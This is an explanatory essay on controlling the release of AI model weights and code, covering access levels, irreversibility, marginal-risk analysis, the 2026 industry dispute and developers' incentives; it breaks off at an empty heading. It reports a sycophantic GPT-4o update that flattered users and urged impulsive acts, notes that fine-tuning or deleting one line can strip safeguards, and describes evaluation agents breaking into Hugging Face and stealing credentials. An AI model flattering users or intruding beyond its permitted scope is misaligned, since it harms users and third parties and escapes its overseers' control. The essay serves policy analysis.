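# Controlling the release of AI source code and model weights

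## What is released when an AI model is published

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and calculates a continuation of it. Instead of writing the rules for this calculation by hand, developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is close to what they want. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

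Once a model is trained, its developer has to decide who gets the weights. It can keep them on its own machines and sell answers, or put them on the internet for anyone to copy. It faces similar decisions about the model's source code (the human-readable programs that train, test or run it) and the papers that explain the method. Publication lets outsiders inspect a model, adapt it to their own language or trade, and use it without sending private data to a supplier. It also lets them strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the files back. Most of the dispute over release is about how much each of these facts matters for a particular model.

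### The parts of a model

In August 2025 OpenAI published a model called gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. Training it took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to one chip running for about 240 years. Anyone can download the trained weights for free.

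Alongside the weights, OpenAI released code for running the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into the short units, or tokens, that the model processes) and the results of its own tests. It did not release the training code or the training data. The card describes the data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, programming and general knowledge, from which OpenAI had filtered out harmful material, especially on hazardous biology.

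Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, went through the components of a model and asked what each one allows a recipient to do. Condensed, their answers look like this:

| Component | Alone | In combination |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, which defines the architecture (the model's layers and their connections) and adjusts the weights | Learn how to train similar models | With training data and enough computing power, train a model from start to finish |
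| Inference code, which runs the finished model | See how the developer runs the model and tries to prevent misuse | With weights and architecture, use the model |
| Training data | Study what the model learned from | With architecture and training code, train a model |
| Trained weights | Nothing | With the architecture, run the model or train it further at very low computing cost |
| Evaluation results and the tests behind them | See how the developer measured the model's abilities | With a retrained model, check how well it performs |
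| Paper on the method | Learn which techniques make training efficient | With data and computing power, get a better model for the same money |

Weights are the part people argue about most, but they do nothing until software arranges them into a working model. Other developers can easily write that software, or have a language model write it, and it need not match the original. So a developer that publishes weights and architecture has in practice published the model. Any safeguards in the surrounding code may be lost, however. According to Seger and colleagues, a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code.

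Publishing the code without the weights gives away much less, because the recipient must still pay for training. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing for a leading model in 2023 cost 10 to 100 million dollars, which only large technology companies, states and a few well-funded start-ups could afford. But this barrier falls over time, as the cost of matching GPT-3, the strongest such model of 2020, dropped from at least 4.6 million dollars to about 450,000 in a little over two years. Neither the code nor the weights contain the engineers' unwritten know-how, which is often very helpful for training advanced models and sometimes necessary.

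People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the benign example of users adding text from a language or culture missing from the original training data. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and whoever does this can share the altered copy.

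A published model can still be hard to use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between making a component available and making it accessible, which depends on hardware, money and skill. They estimate that even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in 2024, needs at least eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines is often more realistic.

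### Why "open source" is a loose label

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where since 1998 it has meant that anyone may view, use, change and redistribute the source code under a licence that meets ten criteria. Among other things, the licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use. Many AI releases don't meet this definition because of their licence alone. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, but the model's terms shut out commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs.

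The licence of gpt-oss raises no such difficulty, since OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. But the release gives users less than source code gives a programmer, who can read how an ordinary program works and rebuild it. Nobody can read 117 billion weights in that way, and nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce them without the training data and code, which OpenAI has not released. This is typical of open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable ones and found none that came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

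Some releases include more than the weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with weights, training data and code, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, somewhere in between. The OECD, in *AI openness*, likewise treats openness as a spectrum, because a developer can open or restrict code, documentation, data and weights separately. The more exact term for the common case is "open-weight model", meaning one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the code and data are public. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer.

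### Degrees of access

There are several options between keeping a model secret and making it public. In 2023, Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face described them as a gradient. Lambert draws on her gradient, as do Seger and colleagues.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model, as with DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next option is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and outsiders send requests through a web page or, from their own programs, through an API. The provider can filter requests, close accounts and, if it lets customers fine-tune the model through the service, inspect the data they use. It may open the service to everyone or only to people it has vetted. Structured access is the general name for letting people use a model on conditions that the developer can enforce, without giving them the weights.

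Developers can also vet who downloads a model, though this is much less secure. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. A week later someone leaked them, and they have been on the public internet since. In the most open releases, anyone may download the weights, and sometimes the data and training code as well.

Some steps on this gradient are larger than others. A developer that hosts a model can still withdraw access, even from millions of strangers, but one that sends the weights to fifty trusted researchers has to rely on each of them to handle the weights responsibly.

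Access to a model can also widen over time. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019, citing fears of spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and gathers evidence at each step before taking the next. Not every delay is a staged release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October 2026 and, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 4 November. They appeared on Hugging Face as promised, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, attributes such gaps mostly to commercial motives now, though they once reflected safety reviews. It puts the typical gap at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American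 ones.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2025 show what a developer gives up by publishing. On Thursday 24 April, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and OpenAI launched the update anyway. Over the weekend, its staff monitored use of the model and user feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was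 out of service five days after the rollout began.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the August release of gpt-oss with the GPT-4o rollback, noting that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and that OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. OpenAI wrote at launch that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it could not add protections or revoke access afterwards. This was one reason it ran worst-case tests before publishing.

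If the sycophancy had appeared in gpt-oss instead, OpenAI would have had to learn of it without seeing how people used the model on their own machines. It could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it, and anyone who liked the flaw would have had a reason not to. Deleting the files from Hugging Face would have left every existing copy intact. Some releases have no central page to delete. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to escape control by any one party.

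The claim that release is irreversible needs some qualification. NTIA considers a model's size and use important to whether takedown requests can work, since large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible once services stop hosting it. Takedowns could therefore limit access to a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and which RedMonk considers impractical to run locally. They would probably have less effect on a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

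The power to withdraw a model also has a drawback for users, because a provider that can remove a bad update overnight can just as easily remove a version on which someone has built a product or an experiment. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a local copy stays the same and depends on no one else.

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it cannot undo a release. This asymmetry is hard to handle because researchers do most of their work on models that are already out. As NTIA warned, the findings that would justify withholding a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

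### Who publishes strong weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also publish large models. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. The comparison Amazon published with Ergo includes none of the fully open models on Lambert's list.

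Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, though Google publishes a smaller family called Gemma. Anthropic declined to offer the general public even hosted access to its Mythos model, out of concern that the model would make software flaws trivial to exploit.

Few companies have held to one policy. OpenAI eventually released the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and later published the weights of gpt-oss. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in spring 2026, describing it as unsuitable for open release. By December, Amazon was listing a Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models. Amazon itself only recently embraced open weights. A year before Ergo, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said that open-weight models are expensive to build and often have no obvious way to recoup their cost. Of the 96 models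 that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

### Three kinds of measure

Nobody can recall published weights, so controls must either take effect before release or limit what recipients can do with the files. Developers carry out most of the technical measures. They can host the model instead of publishing it, guard the weights against theft, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to build safeguards that survive later tampering.

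Through legal measures, the state can require export licences, impose testing duties or hold developers liable for harm. Seger and colleagues argue that governments will need such powers when the stakes are high enough, because developers may not assess risks voluntarily. The terms of a model's licence fall between technical and legal measures, because the developer writes them but needs the courts to enforce them. NTIA notes that enforcement can be hard.

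Professional measures depend on researchers, who decide what to work on, what to publish and how much detail to include, influenced by their consciences and their colleagues' expectations. These decisions cover papers and methods as well as weights, and researchers often make them well before there is a finished model for a company to guard or a regulator to examine.

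## When publication helps defenders and when it helps attackers

When researchers publish a dangerous finding, it reaches both people who might misuse it and people who might guard against it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out which group gains more. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI described its delay in releasing the full model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker before telling the public.

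OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and published it, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat and that attackers could easily build their own generators. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often hold for software flaws but doubt that they hold as well for AI.

### Who can use the knowledge

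Shevlane and Dafoe begin by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication gives them little. Researchers often also argue for publishing on the grounds that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

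Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A publication may contain everything they need, or one ingredient that is useless without a lot of money and skill. Even defensive research can help them, since someone who knows how a detector works can find ways to evade it.

Publication therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight is most useful to strong engineers who would not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker engineers, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. So publication can still do harm even if some governments could train their own models, because many would-be attackers have far fewer resources.

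Defenders may already know about a danger, in which case a warning adds little. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a remedy and whether they can find one. The remedy then has to spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas someone has to replace faulty door locks one at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science. A paper could make misuse somewhat easier and still be worth publishing.

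### Why software flaws and viruses come out differently

For software flaws, the answers to nearly all these questions favor publication. Attackers could often find the flaw themselves, since this is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. There is a reasonable case for publishing the flaw once the maker has had time to prepare.

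Publishing research on how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders much less, because there may be no good remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV. In their starkest example, nuclear engineering, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better bunkers.

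Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws, because they exploit the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can change or would want to. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring people's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases.

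A model that finds software flaws is an awkward case. The remedy for each flaw is still a patch, but responsible disclosure works because the software's maker hears about the flaw first. Publishing a model that can find thousands of flaws gives no maker that head start. Timing seems to me to matter as much as openness here, because defenders would gain a lot from using such a model for some months before its weights were published.

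In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He suggested that anyone who found the answer obvious should think twice about sharing the algorithms and weights of human-level AI. Critics replied that biologists do share such sequences. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, lets anyone download the smallpox genome.

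The reply shows that the answer is not obvious, but it does not show that sharing the genome was wise, and some scientists think it was a mistake. Someone with the smallpox genome still needs a laboratory, materials and rare skills to produce a live virus, and governments can control some of the materials, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run them. In this respect, weights are more like the virus than its genome. Many models can't do anything very dangerous, so the comparison does not settle whether to publish a particular one. But a model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work would weaken one of the main reasons for thinking that the public genome is safe.

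### Measuring what a release adds

A language model can give accurate information about a pathogen, but so can Wikipedia. For this reason Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. They propose six steps for assessing it. Here they are applied to scam emails, with numbers invented purely for illustration:

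1. **Identify the threat**, including who the attackers are and what they would do. Suppose criminals use a newly published model to write scam emails tailored to office workers.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Criminals already send a million such emails a year without AI.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Filters stop 90% of the emails, so 100,000 arrive. One recipient in a hundred falls for the scam, which makes 1,000 victims.
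4. **Estimate the marginal risk.** With the published model, criminals send three million emails and get 3,000 victims, an increase of 2,000. But suppose that without it they would have used a closed model through its provider's service, evaded the safeguards and sent 2.5 million emails. That would have made 2,500 victims, so publishing the weights adds only 500.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Email providers adapt the published model to recognise scams, and their filters improve from 90% to 95%. Now there are 1,500 victims, 1,000 fewer than if criminals had used the closed model and the filters had stayed as they were.
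6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The release reduces harm only if the improved filters stop more than about 91.7% of emails. If they stop 91%, it adds 200 victims.

The answer changes from 2,000 more victims to 1,000 fewer, depending on the comparison and on what defenders do. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement about open models arises for the same reason, because researchers cover different steps of the analysis and make different assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

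They also worked through two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had free tools, there was no evidence that they had used open models successfully this way, and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had been able to fake such images for years, but now someone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the model with others who had no special skills. Many image models could run on a laptop or even a phone.

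Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software flaws in February 2024, and it needs redoing. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe now that AI agents can carry out whole intrusions.

The method has other limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Also, if each developer compares its model with those already available, each may correctly find that its own adds little risk, even as the total grows a lot.

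People disagree more deeply about what to do when the evidence is poor. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that developers should publish advanced models only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. This requirement seems too strict for scam emails, where the harm would show up fairly quickly and people could respond, but much more reasonable for pandemics, where the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

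### Early benefits and a smaller lead

Openness could do harm in ways other than misuse. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017), examines how openness affects the race to build very advanced AI. It mainly discusses source code and scientific ideas, but much of its argument also applies to weights.

Bostrom thought the near-term effects of openness were mostly good. Copying software costs almost nothing, so making it free lets more people benefit sooner. The effect on later progress is harder to predict. Companies might invest less in research if they had to give away the results, though they would still have some reasons to invest, such as attracting researchers who like to publish.

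The main worry was about the final stages of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. Suppose the leader has built an extremely capable system and needs six more months to develop and test a way to control it. With a year's lead, it can wait. If several rivals are just behind, a less careful one may take the lead while it waits. The leader could also lose its lead by adopting a safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower.

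The best open-weight models are currently three months behind the best closed models, which is half the length of Bostrom's hypothetical pause. The leading developers also compete with each other's closed models, and would do so even if nobody published weights, so this gap doesn't show that publication is the main source of pressure on them.

Openness could also have important long-term benefits, because it reduces the chance that one developer will monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outsiders look for safety problems. Bostrom suggested that this outside help might be especially useful for safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He therefore thought openness about safety methods and goals looked better than openness about source code.

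Bostrom gives a simple model of why secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and one researcher finds each idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found any particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers working together, the corresponding probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*) and *q*^*k*. So the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

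For example, if the group has ten members and *ry* is 0.1, then *p* is about 9.5% and *q* is about 63%. If one idea is missing, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If three are missing, it is about 290 times as likely. Publishing the earlier ideas leaves each team fewer to find for itself, which helps small teams catch up.

Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. In particular, it leaves out the cost of computing, which matters more once everyone has the algorithms. If computing is the bottleneck, openness may shift influence towards those who are already rich and powerful. Kapoor and colleagues similarly expect open models to increase competition in some markets but not among suppliers of computing and specialised chips.

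### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the dispute became much more public. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. US officials were also scrutinising Chinese ones. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, defended open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days on the company's website.

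Both sides have money at stake. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that he coauthored the letter. Nvidia sells chips that many people use to run downloaded models, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.9 billion dollars. Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't determine which are right.

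The signatories and Amodei largely agree about competition. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models.

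**Concentration of power.** The signatories worry that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in a few companies' hands. Amodei worries mainly that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes its models, and he wants to address it mainly by restricting the supply of chips. It may well be the greater danger, but the signatories' concern about power within democratic countries remains.

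In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident planning a protest with AI. If she uses a hosted chatbot, the company can read her questions and the government may be able to demand them. If she runs a model on her own computer, no company receives them. Gladstein, who trains activists through the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet good enough for the AI assistants that activists need. Local models still offer more privacy, although the police can download them too.

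The signatories say that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, just as transparency can make open-source software more secure. Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The signatories are right that open weights help researchers find problems. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on the safety and inner workings of models requires the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

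The comparison with software is weak when it comes to fixing the problems. Users of open-source software generally want security patches, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime will avoid or remove new safeguards. Developers could also give weights to selected researchers without publishing them, though the researchers would need permission from the company they were checking.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities, and they give cybersecurity as an example. Amodei, whose example is biology, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

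Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that both could be right about their own examples. Defenders can patch software much faster than they can protect people against a new virus, so the case for publishing a model that is good at both cybersecurity and virology can't rest on cybersecurity alone.

Amodei slightly overstates the signatories' position when he describes them as asserting that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more. They wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which I think is the weakest part of their position. That rule is sensible for scams and many cyberattacks, but it would mean waiting too long to act on a model that might help cause a pandemic. Amodei would instead require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through safety testing before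 release.

### Abuse images and the Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest documented harm from open models is sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined number of realistic AI images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029.

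We cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase open models caused, but the way people make such images is good reason to think that open weights matter. The foundation explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in the photographs again. A provider can refuse to allow such training on its own servers, but nobody can stop offenders from doing it on their own computers.

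Publishing an image generator does little to help defenders remove abusive images from websites or prosecute the people who make them, and even a prompt removal comes after the image exists. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated abuse material could overwhelm the police. They also think it is too late to stop the spread of the general-purpose image models already available, and recommend going after versions tailored for abuse and the people who distribute them. Restraint can still make a difference with the next generation of models, which is a reason to be more careful with them.

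The best-known defensive use of an open model comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect and investigate the attack.

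Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that GLM 5.2 helped the company investigate an intrusion, but not that it helped detect it. The company first noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model. It then used GLM 5.2 to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched. With AI, this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

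Hugging Face had first tried leading closed models through their providers' services. The analysis involved submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker could have used GLM 5.2 in the same way. It also does not show that closed models are safe. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the attack, but the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August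 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports on an investigation of these agents.

Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But a team that had not applied before an attack might have to wait for approval while the intruders were still inside, and it would also have to send its stolen credentials to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

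## Why people publish when restraint would serve everyone better

A developer that publishes a model keeps most of the rewards, while any harm falls mainly on other people. If the harm is large enough, everyone, including the developers, may end up worse off than if all developers had held back. Good intentions don't fully solve the problem, because one overoptimistic group can release what all the others would have kept private.

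### Credit, careers and the habit of sharing

Researchers publish partly to get credit for their work. Shevlane describes how this usually happens in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Authors submit a short paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, where other researchers review its scientific merit. Once the paper is published, anyone may use its ideas. The authors can insist on a citation, but the conference gives them no say in how others apply their work. The first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the work and will soon need something to show an employer.

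The credit goes to whoever publishes first. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, scientists win honours and prizes with claims to originality and precedence. A team that spends six months checking whether its method is safe to publish may lose the credit to another team that publishes it in the meantime.

Researchers also expect each other to share code and models. Shevlane compares the code behind a paper to a biologist's lab notebook, which others need to repeat the experiment, and points out that the best description of a trained model is the model itself. Many AI systems therefore reach the internet as by-products of research. They have what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", meaning that people treat them as scientific knowledge rather than as machines that might be dangerous.

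AI researchers valued free access to research before they worried about misuse. In 2001, 40 people resigned from the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* and started a new one that charged neither readers nor authors (Techdirt, 2018). When Springer Nature later announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*, one of the 40, Thomas Dietterich, led a boycott. By 15 May 2018, about 3,000 people had pledged not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it, according to a report in *Science* excerpted by Price (2018) in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. Dietterich said the purpose was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources. The journal replied that it respected this position but thought it could exist alongside free journals, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers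 will boycott a science journal* (2018).

Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* cites the backlash as evidence of the field's strong norms around openness. The backlash is good evidence that researchers wanted papers to be free to read. But the dispute was about who pays for access, and someone could have signed the statement and still wanted to withhold a model that helps people make viruses.

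Where sharing is the norm, restraint is harder because researchers have to justify withholding their work but not publishing it. Shevlane found that people who tried to change this norm through staged release or conference ethics rules met resistance and made slow progress. Some of the resistance came from honest disagreement, which Whittlestone and Ovadya trace partly to different beliefs about whether withholding research prevents misuse. A researcher who thinks attackers will get a method anyway has little reason to give up the credit for publishing it.

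### What companies gain by giving models away

Companies that let their staff publish can more easily hire researchers who care about their reputations, as Bostrom noted in his work on openness. They may also attract outside developers. Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that open models had brought large companies into AI because those companies wanted to build their own custom software, according to CIO Dive.

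Developers have to weigh these benefits against the cost of training. One way to recoup it is to make money on a complement, a product that people use together with the model. When models become cheaper, people use them more and need more chips and data centres to run them.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, is the clearest case. It plans to spend 26 billion dollars on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. It spent another 6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers, as Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*. Nvidia's latest release, Nemotron 4 Super, came out in early December with the slogan "own your own intelligence", according to Martindale (2026) in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. The company is fairly frank about its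 motive. Huang says that free AI means more demand for chips, according to the headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026), and Nvidia printed a remark by the consultants Bain & Company that "open ecosystems drive hardware adoption" in its own conference brochure.

Nvidia also has reason to want many small customers instead of a few large ones. Three direct customers provided 54% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to Bao (鲍) in *英伟达开源战略升级*, an analysis of its open-model strategy. Some of these may be manufacturers or distributors buying for others, but the largest users of AI chips can bargain hard, and Amazon and Google are already replacing some Nvidia chips with their own designs. Thousands of companies running different models would find it much harder to do either. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Nvidia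 also has a defensive motive, because Chinese open-weight models increasingly run well on other companies' chips and a good free model from Nvidia gives developers a reason to stay with its hardware.

Chinese developers have different reasons. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed Chinese start-ups how much attention an open release could attract when they needed investors and staff. Limited access to chips also makes it hard for them to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, users can supply the computing power themselves. Alibaba may also benefit if people who build on its Qwen models buy its cloud services.

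The Chinese government has its own interest in these releases. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China, and that cheap open models challenge the high prices American companies depend on. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company that is behind gives up less by publishing than the leader would, because it could not have charged as much for its model, and it may take customers from the leader.

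Most of these explanations come from outsiders, and Webster says that open release may or may not lead to revenue. But none of the motives depends on whether the model is safe.

### Ten groups and a shared cost

A simple example shows how sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. Suppose ten groups have each trained a powerful model. Any group that publishes gains 3 units of combined money and prestige. Each publication also makes every group lose 2 units, including the one that published, because criminals use the models against all of them.

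Publishing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the group that does it, whatever the others do:

| Other groups that publish | Result if this group publishes | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −9 | −10 |
| 9 | −17 | −18 |

So all ten groups publish. Each gains 3 and loses 20, ending at −17. If they had all held back, each would have ended at 0. Explaining this to them would not help, because publishing was already each group's best choice. A group that publishes gains 3 and bears only 2 of the 20 units of harm it causes.

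A fairly small change in the rewards would stop this. If a group lost slightly more than 1 in fines or reputation by publishing a dangerous model, it would no longer gain from publishing. Agreements can also help, even if some groups don't join. If two groups both promise to hold back, each gives up 3 and avoids 4. Each would do better by breaking the promise while the other kept it, but the other would notice, since nobody can publish weights in secret.

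The example assumes that every publication does the same amount of harm. But once one group has published a dangerous model, a second model of similar ability may add much less harm. The first release then does the most harm, and a single group can make it.

### The unilateralist's curse

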